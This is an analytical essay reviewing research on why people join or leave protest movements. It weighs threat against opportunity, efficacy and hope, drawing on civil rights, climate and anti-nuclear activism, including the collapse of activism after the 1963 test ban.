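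Platt used data on individuals from 1980 to 1994 and found more support for threat as a driver of mobilization. Black Americans were more politically active when they faced an external threat, had better access to policymakers and had stronger social networks, though these effects depended on education and income. The result for access seems to contradict Jenkins and colleagues, who found less protest as black representation grew. Both could be right if people with better access protest less but are more politically active in other ways. Jenkins and colleagues make the same point, noting that black Americans became more likely to vote, lobby Congress and win in court. A fall in protest is therefore weak evidence of demobilization unless the researcher has also checked whether protesters turned to other political activity.

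### One event, two labels

Jenkins and colleagues coded a Republican campaign as an "ally" in the earlier part of their data and as a "threat" in the later part. They gave sensible historical reasons for the change, but every researcher in this field has to make such choices, and they often determine what a study appears to show.

In a separate study of American student protest between 1930 and 1990, Van Dyke found that students protested more under Republican presidents and governors, which she interpreted as an effect of threat. If students held 30 protests a year under Republican presidents and 20 under Democrats (invented numbers), researchers could interpret the difference in three ways. One could conclude that a hostile president adds 10 protests, so threat mobilizes. Another could conclude that a friendly president removes 10, so protest falls as opportunity expands, as in the downward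 half of Eisinger's curve. A third could conclude that students lost their usual access to the White House under Republicans and protested instead.

These researchers agree on all the facts. The president is always either a Republican or a Democrat, so the variable for one party is one minus the variable for the other. If protest is a + bR, where R is 1 under a Republican and 0 under a Democrat, it is also (a + b) − bD, where D is 1 under a Democrat and 0 under a Republican. No amount of data on presidents and protests can therefore show whether protest responds to Republican presidents or to Democratic ones.

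The two explanations do make different predictions about other situations. If the students protested because they were threatened, a hostile president who convincingly promised to leave them alone should calm them, even if he still refused to meet them. If they protested because they had lost access, the promise should make little difference, but regular meetings might end the protests. A movement against a catastrophic risk could face either situation. The first is more worrying because a promise may calm the movement without reducing the danger.

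The line between threats and grievances is just as uncertain. Jenkins and colleagues classed unemployment and Vietnam deaths as grievances. Almeida treats mass unemployment as a threat and cites Van Dyke and Soule's work on militias in support. Threat means the harm people can expect if nothing changes, and mounting deaths in Vietnam raised that harm for a young black man facing the draft. If both variables were reclassified as threats, the study would have found two effects of threat instead of none. Jenkins and colleagues also counted repressive threat, as well as the harm of doing nothing, in their definition of threat.

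Jenkins and colleagues offered a promising explanation for why studies of allies disagree. Other researchers had found less feminist and student protest under Democratic presidents, whereas they found more black protest when northern Democrats were strong and their party held the presidency. Their explanation is that black Americans began as outsiders who needed protection before they could protest safely, while the women's movement had good access to Congress and the White House almost from the start and so had less reason to embarrass its allies by protesting. This agrees with Meyer's argument about marginal and middle-class movements. However, it explains a few known cases, and to test it properly, researchers would need to predict the behavior of movements they hadn't yet examined.

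### When a threat meets an organization

The studies described so far test threat and opportunity as competing explanations for mobilization in the same year. Comparisons of particular campaigns suggest that the two may instead affect mobilization in different ways at different times.

In his 2003 study of El Salvador, Almeida argued that organizations formed during a relatively open period carried protest into a later, more threatening one. An opportunity could thus contribute to protest years after it had ended. A yearly regression without a measure of those organizations would show repression and protest rising together and attribute none of the protest to the open period.

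Almeida (2010), in *Globalization and Collective Action*, described a similar sequence across the developing world. When a government that had begun to liberalize canceled elections, withdrew the freedom to organize and violently repressed the opposition, movements often became more radical, so the threat changed how people fought as well as how many took part. El Salvador was one of several repressive states where strong revolutionary movements emerged.

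Perceived opportunity can also influence how groups respond to an ongoing threat. In 2005, Reese, Giedritis and Vega compared campaigns against the privatization of welfare services and found the most extensive and disruptive action where labor and community groups thought their political chances were good or improving. Groups facing the same kind of threat responded differently, and some did nothing. Their responses also depended on how important the issue seemed, what resources they had and which tactics they knew. Some groups responded to early defeats by trying to widen their opportunities, so those opportunities were partly a result of the campaigns. This research is valuable because it covers activists' beliefs as well as the conditions around them, but beliefs are hard to reconstruct after a campaign, when people already know whether they won.

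Almeida's account of protests against economic austerity covers many more countries. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, governments cut subsidies and raised prices in return for international loans. Almeida cites John Walton's study of 22 major austerity protests between 1976 and 1987, 19 of which followed a dramatic rise in the cost of living. In June 1983, neighborhood groups in Costa Rica blocked main roads over higher electricity charges until the government agreed to negotiate. Most of the early austerity campaigns were brief.

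The later protests, from the 1990s onward, often took place in more democratic countries. Almeida expected threat to produce stronger and longer protest where people were free to form organizations and work with political parties. In Costa Rica, two marches in 2007 against a free trade agreement each drew up to 150,000 people, and the opposition forced the first referendum in the country's history.

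The comparison is suggestive, but the threat changed along with the political system. Early protesters mainly opposed price rises, which a government can reverse in a day. Later ones often opposed privatization, which was an issue in nearly 40 percent of more than 280 Latin American campaigns between 1995 and 2001. A fight over who owns the water supply may take longer than one over an electricity bill. The public-sector unions at the center of many campaigns were also both threatened and well organized, so it is difficult to tell whether threat or organization led them to protest. Because these studies start from lists of protests, they can't show how many price rises people accepted without protesting.

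### Suddenly imposed grievances

Accidents allow a different kind of test because they can change what people fear within hours. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Edward Walsh, who studied protest in the surrounding communities, used the term "suddenly imposed grievance" for a hardship or danger that an event brings on people all at once.

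The idea of a sudden grievance answers the old objection that grievances can't explain the timing of protest. The plant was there before the accident, so its presence can't explain a new protest, but the fear the accident caused can. A sudden grievance also gives people a place and a company to blame, which a gradual danger often doesn't.

An accident creates opportunity as well as threat. It brings reporters, official inquiries and politicians who want to be seen listening, all of which make protest more likely to succeed. Some protest that seems driven by fear may therefore be a response to opportunity. The concept also concerns how danger arrives, so separate evidence would be needed to show that people leave a movement as quickly as they joined when the danger suddenly seems to lift.

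A false alarm in Hawaii in 2018 came closer to isolating the effect of perceived danger. Authorities warned of an incoming ballistic missile when there was none. The actual danger had not changed, so any effects of the alert came from belief. Bergstrand and Robertson (2020) ran an online experiment in the following days to see how the scare affected people's willingness to engage in activism and their concern about wider issues. They concluded that emotions were an important link between the experience of threat and its effects. But they asked what people were willing to do, and people who say they are willing to act often don't.

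### Letters and phone calls

Researchers can avoid this gap between what people say and what they do, and much of the labeling problem, by assigning messages at random. Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, worked with the Ohio branch of NARAL, an organization that lobbied for abortion rights. They sent one of three letters to each of 9,000 women, all registered Democrats living where the organization had many members. None of the women were members themselves, and most had probably ignored its letters before, so the study tested recruiting sympathizers rather than keeping activists.

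Every letter asked the woman who received it for a membership contribution and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton for her to sign and return. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were trying to restrict abortion, and the opportunity letter that powerful members were trying to remove existing restrictions. Both of these letters described real bills, and the third letter mentioned neither effort.

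About 7,700 letters arrived. Six women who received the plain letter gave money, compared with 11 who received the threat letter and 10 who received the opportunity letter. Postcards were returned by 28 women who received the plain letter, 23 who received the threat letter and 39 who received the opportunity letter. Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increases donations and opportunity increases messages to the president. They suggested that people who expect a legislative fight see a lobbying group as the best defense, whereas people who hear of a favorable bill want to encourage a president who already agrees with them.

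That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each effect met only a lenient threshold, a one-tailed p-value below 0.10, and only one more woman donated after the threat letter than after the opportunity letter. The difference between the letters is clearer for postcards, where the opportunity letter did better (p ≈ 0.05 in a simple two-tailed comparison of the counts).

Even the plain letter opened by warning that abortion was harder to obtain than at any time since the Supreme Court had legalized it. Miller and Krosnick therefore compared a new threat with a long-standing grievance, not with the absence of bad news. All three letters also told recipients that their help could make a difference. This may matter a good deal, since Cruz Nichols argues that threatening messages can immobilize people by making them feel less equipped to respond.

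*Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* (Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2019) reports larger experiments conducted by telephone. In the first, callers encouraged people in four states to vote in the 2010 election. One script was about improving the economy and enjoying clean air, and the other was about avoiding job losses and protecting clean air. Mann and colleagues then checked public records to see who had voted.

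The researchers worried that the effect of a few words might fade before election day, so in three further experiments the caller offered to connect people to their governor's office immediately. The governor wanted to weaken one rule on carbon pollution and another on waste pits at oil and gas wells. Some people heard what they would gain by keeping the rule, and others heard what they would lose without it. The table shows how many people acted in each set of experiments.

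| Action | Plain letter | Threat or loss | Opportunity or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donating to NARAL Ohio | 0.23% | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| Returning a postcard to the president | 1.08% | 0.91% | 1.52% |
| Voting in 2010 | – | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Calling about the carbon rule, December 2011 | – | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| Calling about the waste rule, January 2012 | – | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Calling about the waste rule, April 2012 | – | 23.3% | 22.9% |

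Only the January result was statistically significant, and it disappeared when Mann and colleagues repeated the experiment in April with the same scripts and about twice as many people. Pooling all four experiments, they found that talk of losses raised participation by 0.9 percentage points (standard error 0.8). The true difference could easily be zero and is unlikely to exceed about 2.5 points.

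Loss aversion seemed to work well in politics in the January experiment but failed in April. That failure is a good reason to be careful with Miller and Krosnick's results, which rest on far fewer responses and which no study considered here has repeated in the same form.

But these experiments are better evidence about wording than about threat. In all three sets of calls to the governor, both scripts warned that she might dismantle the rule, so everyone heard that they could lose something, and only the description of the consequences varied. Mann and colleagues showed that campaigners gain little by rephrasing a benefit as a loss. They didn't compare people who faced a threat with people who faced none, so their results don't refute Tilly's hypothesis, which still has little experimental support.

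### Who stays

The experiments all recorded a single response, and most of the statistical studies counted foundings or protests without following the people involved. These studies therefore barely address the central question about catastrophic risk, which is whether people keep participating when they feel less afraid.

Miller and Krosnick also suggested that a group that keeps announcing emergencies may start to look manipulative, or ineffective because the emergency never ends. They thought threat might work well for recruiting new members but poorly for keeping them active. They had no data on this and called for research. If they are right, a movement built on alarm could lose people even if neither the danger nor the talk of it declined.

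The militias are an example of how studying a movement's growth may reveal little about its decline. The number of patriot groups fell after 1996, to a reported 143 in 2003. Observers mentioned disillusionment, fear of arrest and a drift toward underground groups. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 may also have turned members' anger away from enemies at home. Falling unemployment might have contributed too, but none of these explanations is simply the reverse of why the movement grew.

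Jenkins and colleagues cite Tarrow's argument that minor victories encourage more protest, because they show that the authorities will give way, while major victories that settle widespread grievances demobilize people. They didn't test this argument, since they would have had to sort a movement's victories by size across many areas of policy. The sorting would be unusually difficult for a catastrophic risk. People who had been very worried about a danger may see a treaty that removes its most frightening part as a major victory, even if it is a minor one judged by the danger that remains.

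## Efficacy and hope: why many threatened people do not act

A frightened person can reduce her fear by trying to reduce the danger. She can also stop thinking about it, tell herself it is exaggerated, or stay away from wherever it seems worst. If she believes acting would work, the danger gives her a reason to act. If she doesn't, she will expect a campaign to take up her time and keep the fear in her mind for no benefit, so it is easier to deny the danger or withdraw. A more frightening warning may then make her less likely to join.

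*How to Sound the Alarms* (Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz, 2020) argues that research on political threats to Latino Americans has often predicted more protest than usually occurs. That research concentrated on two periods when people did mobilize, the mid-1990s in California and the national marches of 2006. The studies the paper reviews also include many people who withdrew. Even Latino citizens have avoided doctors, the police, public transportation and their children's teachers for fear that contact with officials would get a relative deported. But some of the people who avoided officials still went to protests and meetings.

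Both the amount of fear and its source seem to affect whether people act. Azab and Santoro found in 2017 that Arab Americans with moderate fear were more likely to act than those with high fear. Zepeda-Millán argued that people mobilize more easily against a hostile bill than against immigration raids, because a bill has a single source and has not yet taken effect.

These cases are only a rough guide to catastrophic risk. An immigrant who fears deportation may stay home because protest seems hopeless or because it could get her noticed, and the second reason is repressive threat. Someone who worries about nuclear war or climate change usually faces no such punishment for attending a legal march, so if she stays away, it is more likely because she doubts that marching would work.

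### Efficacy, hope and reassurance

Those doubts can concern personal efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution makes a difference, or group efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together. Someone can be sure that a million marchers would change government policy and also sure that her own presence wouldn't matter. Raising group efficacy therefore doesn't solve the free-rider problem and may make it worse, because a campaign that looks certain to win needs her less.

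People feel hope when they want an outcome and think it is possible. A climate activist may consider her organization very capable and still feel hopeless because she thinks the damage is irreversible. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren reported in 2018 that group efficacy predicted collective action only when hope was high.

Reassurance can make people optimistic without giving them a reason to act, because they expect the danger to pass whatever they do. Some researchers have therefore expected hopeful appeals to encourage free riding. Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz cite evidence against this from Brader and from Valentino and colleagues, who found that enthusiasm, a mixture of pride and hope, increased activities such as attending rallies and giving money. The expectation and the findings could both be right if people respond differently to hope that depends on their own efforts and hope that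 doesn't, such as the hope a government usually offers when it announces a treaty.

### Twenty communities with something to fear

Studies that start from protests can't show how often threatened people do nothing. McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to correct this in their 2012 book *Putting Social Movements in their Place*. They complained that researchers usually pick successful struggles and so exaggerate how common movements are and how much they matter. They instead chose 20 American communities because each faced a proposal for a large and environmentally risky energy project, such as a terminal for liquefied natural gas, between 2000 and 2005, and then checked whether anyone had organized against it.

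There was very little opposition overall. *To Act or Not to Act* (Wright and Boudet, 2012) reported that movements emerged in only 10 of the 20 communities. In *Movement Emergence and Success*, McAdam later described the project as a warning to anyone who wanted a recipe for launching a movement, and called sustained movements "exceedingly rare events."

Wright and Boudet thought theories of opportunity and resources had neglected why people in some places were motivated to resist. They concluded that this motivation was shaped by the character of the community rather than by objective measures of the threat. For example, a town that needs jobs and already has a refinery might welcome a gas terminal that a resort town would fight, even if an explosion would be equally bad in both. To explain which places mobilized, they combined community context with residents' capability to act.

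This is some of the best evidence against a theory based on threat alone, because it includes places where nothing happened. It is also consistent with the study of pipelines in developing countries, where conflict was most common when threat and opportunity coincided.

The evidence on particular combinations of conditions is weaker. *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects* (McAdam and Boudet, 2012) used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for sets of conditions that go together with an outcome. But five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so 20 communities can't cover them all, and some of the combinations identified may depend on one or two towns. Capability also differs from efficacy, because residents may have the money and skills to stop a project without believing that they can.

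A local energy project should be a relatively easy target because it has a site, a company behind it and officials who can refuse permission. Yet people organized in only half of these communities. Most catastrophic risks offer none of these advantages, so people who say they are worried may never protest.

### What goes together with taking part

Psychologists have studied individual motives much more than towns. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 results in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* and found medium-sized effects for perceived injustice, efficacy and identity. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) updated this analysis in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, using 1,235 results from 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added morality as a fourth motive.

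Identity here means seeing oneself as a member of the group. It was most strongly linked to action when it was political, as when someone thinks of herself as a feminist and not only as a woman. Injustice covers both the judgment that something is unfair and feelings such as anger about it, and the feelings were more closely linked to action than the judgment. Within morality, moral conviction, the belief that something is right or wrong whatever the circumstances, stood out.

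*Coding Western vs. non-Western*, the study's online supplement, separates measures of behavior from measures of intention or support. The table gives the average correlation with each, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Motive | Intention or support | Behavior | Number of behavior results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 | 72 |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.35 | 10 |
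| Injustice, including anger | 0.39 | 0.25 | 49 |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 | 48 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so efficacy shares 16 percent of its variation with intentions but only about 6 percent with behavior. The behavior column includes people's own reports of past actions, as well as easy actions such as signing a petition. Attending a march every month for five years is much more demanding, and its correlation with efficacy may be lower still.

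Morality is the exception, with almost the same correlation in both columns. If that is right, people who think a danger is morally wrong may be more likely to keep their promises to act than people who think they can win. They might also be harder to reassure, because a smaller chance of nuclear war doesn't make it acceptable to threaten to destroy cities. But the behavior figure for morality comes from only 10 results, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.46.

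These correlations don't establish causation. Of the 216 results on efficacy in one of the supplement's comparisons, only seven came from studies that allowed a causal interpretation, though their average was similar to that of the rest. In the other studies, protesting may have made people feel effective, rather than the reverse. All four motives together accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in collective action, leaving much to be explained by opportunity, friends, free time and measurement error.

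A more basic problem for comparing efficacy with threat is that none of the four motives is fear or perceived danger. Injustice is closest, but a person can be furious about an injustice that poses no danger to her, or terrified of an accident that is nobody's fault. The analysis is good evidence that people who believe collective action works are somewhat more likely to take part, but it doesn't show whether danger has less effect on people who lack that belief.

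### Fear and hope together

Experiments can test more directly whether fear moves people to act only when they also have hope. In two studies, Daysh and colleagues (2024) asked 413 and 444 people to think about either a utopian or a dystopian future in relation to climate change. In the first, imagining a utopia made people more hopeful and, through hope, more willing to join in collective climate action. Imagining a dystopia made them less hopeful and, through that, less willing. It didn't make them significantly more afraid, so the effect of fear couldn't be tested in this study. Across both studies, the results suggested that imagining a dystopia could also make people more willing to act when it did frighten them.

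A dystopian message can therefore have opposite effects, and the net effect may depend on which feeling it changes more. Campaign designers would have trouble predicting this.

Bosone and colleagues (2024) gave 300 people descriptions of a future without fossil fuels. The descriptions increased their sense of collective efficacy and their intention to act, alone and with others. The effect seemed stronger among people who saw climate change as a close threat. These results fit better with the idea that threat and hope reinforce each other than with the idea that hope makes people complacent.

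All the results from Daysh and Bosone concern intentions. People who have just imagined a better world may say they will join a protest and then not go. Miller and Krosnick recorded actions, but only donations and postcards. No experiment discussed here has tested how combining fear and hope affects whether people turn up, let alone whether they keep coming.

Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz recommend a "coupled strategy," in which organizers warn of a threat and also propose a change that would leave people better off than before. They draw on survey experiments from Cruz Nichols's 2017 dissertation, but their main example is Not1More, an anti-deportation campaign that began in early 2013. Deportations under President Obama had reached two million and become routine. The campaign publicized the harm that individual deportations did to people, so that each one looked like a new injustice.

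Not1More also had a specific demand. Obama had already used his executive powers to protect some young immigrants from deportation, after two years of pressure from an earlier movement, and the campaign asked him to extend this protection to everyone at risk. He eventually offered it to many parents of American citizens and narrowed enforcement priorities, which was less than the campaign had wanted. The courts blocked the program for parents before it took effect, and the Trump administration restored the earlier enforcement program in 2017.

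The case is a counterexample to the worry that partial success dissolves a movement. Protection for some young people showed that pressure worked, while continued deportations let families see for themselves that the threat remained. A treaty that ends the most frightening part of a danger might also show that pressure works, but it makes the remaining danger harder to see.

One campaign isn't enough to show that hopeful messages made the difference. Not1More also had organizational support from religious institutions, workers' groups and civil rights advocates. Congress was becoming less likely to pass an immigration law, which made a direct appeal to the president more attractive. A campaign with the same allies and only alarming messages might have done just as well.

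### Climate protest after 2019

Climate change is a hard case for a theory that explains mobilization by threat alone, because the danger has grown by almost any measure. The World Meteorological Organization ranked 2024 as the hottest year on record, about 1.5°C above the late-nineteenth-century average.

For a long time the United States had surprisingly little climate protest. Stanford News' *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism* (2017) noted that no effective and sustained grassroots movement had developed, although many polls found that Americans called climate change a major problem. The sociologist, McAdam, applied the usual combination of political opportunities, organizations and shared feelings to the problem in *Social Movement Theory and the Prospects for Climate Change Activism* (2017). According to The Stanford Daily's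 *Sociology professor sheds light on reasons for lack of grassroots climate change* (2017), two of his conditions are that people feel climate change harms them directly and believe that joining a movement would achieve something substantial. The large New York march of 2014 was a single event rather than a sustained movement, so it doesn't contradict him.

In August 2018, the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began her school strike, and students in many countries copied it. Organizers counted more than seven million participants worldwide during one week of September 2019. No later climate mobilization through 2025 was nearly as large. In New York, organizers estimated that 75,000 people marched in September 2023, compared with as many as 400,000 in 2014. In November 2025, tens of thousands marched during the United Nations climate talks in Belém, Brazil. These counts are rough, and a march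 in one city can't be compared directly with a week of global strikes, but the decline is too large to be a counting error.

A defender of the threat theory could fairly object that people respond to perceived danger, which the temperature record does little to measure. Only surveys can answer this objection. Kenward and Brick (2024) surveyed 832 people in Britain across the Extinction Rebellion protests that disrupted London in April 2019. Environmental concern increased nationally, but collective efficacy didn't change overall and mobilization didn't grow much, so concern can evidently rise without bringing many more people out to protest. However, the survey covers only one country, and the largest strikes came five months later.

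#### The pandemic

The pandemic is the best explanation for why the strikes stopped so suddenly. Governments banned large gatherings in the spring of 2020 and closed the schools where strikers had recruited one another. Many of those students had left school by the time the restrictions ended, taking their experience with them. But the restrictions didn't stop huge crowds from protesting the police killing of George Floyd that summer, and they can't directly explain the small climate marches in 2023. At most, the pandemic broke up an organizational base that nobody fully rebuilt.

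#### Repression

Repression of climate activists in Europe is also increasing, according to *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (Ayanian, Adra and colleagues, 2025), including what the paper calls draconian prison sentences. The review found that repression can reduce collective action, increase it or have no effect. In studies of Egypt, Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Hong Kong and Chile, people who expected or experienced punishment could become more willing to act because it made them angrier at the authorities. Portraying protesters as extremists seems more likely to put off sympathizers, who may decide that the movement doesn't represent them.

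In a comparison of 18,746 people in 12 countries, Uysal and colleagues (2024) found that environmental concern was more strongly linked to self-reported collective action where governments used less force against their own people. This suggests that repression deters some worried people from acting. It probably explains little of the drop in turnout from 2019, however, because most participants that year joined legal marches or skipped school, while the people who risk long prison sentences are mainly those who block roads or damage property.

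#### Fatigue

Few people can keep up a high level of activism for years, and those closest to the danger may have the least energy for it. Ettinger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 33 Australian climate activists who had lived through bushfires. The fires made climate change feel more urgent to them. Some did more as a result, but others held steady or cut back because they needed to recover.

Fatigue alone is a weak explanation because movements always lose members and often replace them. It would have to explain why new students didn't take the places of those who left. It is also hard to separate from lost efficacy, since the same weekly strike is more tiring when it seems to achieve nothing.

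#### Lost efficacy

The strikers asked for rapid cuts in emissions, but global emissions continued to rise after pandemic restrictions ended. Many may understandably have concluded that marching didn't work. In 106 interviews by Jansma and colleagues (2024), Extinction Rebellion protesters in the Netherlands justified breaking the law partly by saying that conventional methods had failed. Landmann and Naumann (2024) surveyed 233 people and found that those who thought the school strike movement's actions were ineffective were more supportive of street occupations and property damage.

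These results indicate that some people who lose faith in a method turn to more disruptive ones instead of quitting. Because far fewer people will risk arrest than will attend a legal march, a movement that makes this change could become much smaller even as its remaining members grow more determined. Counting marchers would then exaggerate the loss of commitment.

Partial success could also have contributed. Many governments adopted net-zero emissions targets around the time of the strikes, and some protesters may have felt reassured or moved into political parties, jobs and lobbying. This would look the same as lost efficacy in the crowd figures, since people may stay home either because they think the government has started to solve the problem or because they think it never will.

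A lost sense of efficacy is probably the most plausible reason that the crowds stayed small after the pandemic, and broken networks are a close second. But the evidence is indirect, because the surveys of activists mostly reached people who were still involved and missed many of those who had left. To settle the question, researchers would need to have followed the strikers of 2019 for several years and recorded how their fear, sense of efficacy and ties to other activists changed before they stopped coming.

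### Living with a constant danger

People can leave the climate movement while still thinking the danger is serious, if nothing they do seems to affect it. This differs from leaving because a treaty has made them feel safe. When the danger stays high for decades, people have many chances to conclude that their actions make no difference. They may also get used to the danger, as some psychologists said of people living with nuclear weapons, calling it psychic numbing.

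Visible progress can prevent this, but it is difficult to get right. In terms of the earlier example, each victory increases the fraction of the danger people think they can remove but reduces the danger they see. Participation should last longer when the first effect outweighs the second. A campaign might manage this by winning limited concessions on a problem people can still observe, as Not1More's predecessors did. Doing so is much harder when nobody can observe the danger directly and the main sign of progress is an official announcement that things are safer.

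An organizational base gives people reasons to continue, such as seeing their friends in the group, that depend less on the latest news. Drury and Reicher have argued that taking part also strengthens people's identification with the group, which makes them more likely to take part again. The strong link between political identity and action in Agostini and van Zomeren's analysis is consistent with this, though it can't show that the effect lasts. Protests lasted longer in the California cities with denser activist networks, which is more direct evidence, but those protests lasted months, and a movement against a chronic danger may have to last for decades.

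## The 1963 test ban: activism collapsed while the arms race continued

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They could still test underground and build as many weapons as they liked. Within a year the American campaign that had demanded a test ban was falling apart. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, asked why people who had been so frightened stopped paying attention for about fifteen years while both superpowers went on arming. The case separates perceived from actual danger unusually well, though imperfectly, because the treaty did remove one real danger and fear of war had fallen before anyone signed it.

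### Fallout and the campaign against testing

In 1954, American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, bringing illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to show up in American wheat and milk, and scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. Fallout was already contaminating the milk people had at home, while nuclear war was still a possibility that disrupted nobody's routine, and this difference matters for mobilization.

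The government added to the fear of war by preparing people for it, with school air-raid drills, warning sirens and films on surviving an attack. In 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for nuclear war, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defense booklet. Around then, Gallup asked whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans. Thirty percent described general dread, and 10 percent were pessimistic and unsure that they would wake up alive each day.

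The most important group opposing the tests was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which peace activists started in 1957. It mainly lobbied politicians and bought advertisements. One showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning over a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960 SANE filled Madison Square Garden, and 5,000 of the attendees then marched to the United Nations.

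Student and women's groups held street protests more often. The Student Peace Union had chapters at more than a hundred colleges and peaked at 3,500 members in 1962, according to *Student Peace Union*, an account by Altbach, its former national chairman. In February 1962, a coalition of student groups brought 5,000 people to Washington. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, soon had 50,000 women demonstrating in sixty cities.

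### After the treaty

The Senate approved the treaty by a large majority on September 24, 1963, and even skeptical journalists wrote of hope and euphoria. The following spring, only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention, which had attracted hundreds in earlier years, and the organization disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and new novels and films about nuclear war became rare.

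Boyer reports that the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives the same percentages but dates the second to 1964. Boyer's date is probably right. He cites page 1944 of the published Gallup polls, which run in order of date, and *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller 1979) cites earlier pages, 1908–9, for a poll from the end of 1964.

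A bigger problem with these figures is that Boyer's footnote cites two different books for them, so the pollsters may not have asked the same question in both years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) contains a more consistent series, though it covers all foreign affairs and not only nuclear war. International problems made up 72 percent of the answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question in November 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, and 20 percent in June 1964, confirming that attention fell steeply. But the share was back above half for most of 1965, presumably because of the war in Vietnam, so Americans had stopped thinking about foreign dangers only briefly.

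The Student Peace Union also ended for reasons besides relief. Altbach writes that its leaders dissolved it because they felt unequal to the task and because campus activism had moved to civil rights and to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical multi-issue group. The union itself had begun to move toward civil rights before the treaty. In June 1963, its convention passed a resolution by Morey, Cusick and colleagues (1963) urging students to join the nonviolent civil rights movement. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Student Peace Union Records* reproduces a Wikipedia account that also blames fights between socialist factions. A smaller version of the union started that autumn and lasted until 1967.

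Meanwhile, the arms race continued, and the treaty failed to stop nuclear testing. The United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them with weapons fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) describes a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years, so the earlier period contained only about two years of testing. The annual pace may have been no faster after the treaty than in those two years.

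The weapons are better evidence that the arms race continued. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the SALT I agreements, which limited each side for five years to the missile launchers it already had or was building. By then the United States had developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen warheads, each aimed at a separate target. A country could therefore stay within its launcher limit and still multiply the number of places it could destroy. A researcher at a Swedish peace institute noted that during these years of treaties neither side had given up a weapons system except to replace it with a more modern one.

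### How much of the danger remained?

People in 1963 had at least three things to fear: poisoning by fallout, the outbreak of a nuclear war, and the destruction it would cause. The treaty greatly reduced the first. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the treaty "an arms-control disaster" but thought it might have been an "ecological blessing." A mother who had marched because of strontium-90 in her children's milk had largely won, so she was not being complacent when she stopped marching.

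The other two dangers moved in different directions. Boyer acknowledges that fear of nuclear weapons depends on both the size and nature of the arsenals and how likely people think someone is to use them. He grants that the calm had some rational basis, because relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban crisis. If, to use invented numbers, the yearly chance of nuclear war fell from 2 percent to half a percent while the damage from a war doubled, the expected loss would fall by half despite the larger arsenals.

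Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the two factors affect each other, since a larger arsenal might deter an attack or create more opportunities for an accident. But Mueller gives some grounds for thinking war did become less likely. He argues that the Cold War, or an important phase of it, ended in 1963, and that a series of agreements on arms, trade and other policies followed. Boyer's case is therefore clearest for the arsenals, which grew while attention to them faded. It is much less certain that the total danger grew.

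Americans had also become less afraid of war before the treaty. Mueller analyzed 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 and found that expectations of world war rose with belligerent news and fell with conciliatory news. Researchers can use Smith's collection of Gallup polls to compare these expectations with the state of the campaign.

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | State of the campaign |
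|---|---|---|
| August 1959 | 19% | SANE was growing and students had just founded their union |
| September 1961 | 53% | Women Strike for Peace was about to spread across the country |
| April 1963 | 24% | Washington and Moscow had not yet agreed on a test ban |
| June 1965 | 34% | The original student union was gone and SANE was turning to Vietnam |

The treaty can't have caused the fall to 24 percent in April 1963, because it did not yet exist. Smith attributes the fall to the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis. The table also shows that more people expected war in 1965, when the campaign was collapsing, than in 1959, when it was growing, so the campaign did not shrink simply because people no longer expected war. Concern about fallout could explain the difference, since it was intense in 1959 and had largely gone by 1965. People who feared a world war in 1965 may also have expected it to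 start in Vietnam, and so protested against that war rather than against nuclear weapons.

### Psychic numbing

The best-known psychological explanation for the silence came from Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and used the term "psychic numbing" for the way they deadened their feelings to carry on. He then applied the idea to people who had never experienced a nuclear attack but lived with the prospect of one. In his view, people can accept their own deaths partly because they expect something of themselves to live on in their children, their work or the natural world. A nuclear war could end all of these. People can't bear to think about this, so they push it out of their minds and go about their lives, although the fear remains.

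There are some signs of buried fear. When the lights went out across the northeastern United States one evening in November 1965, more than a year after the student union had disbanded, many people assumed nuclear war had started.

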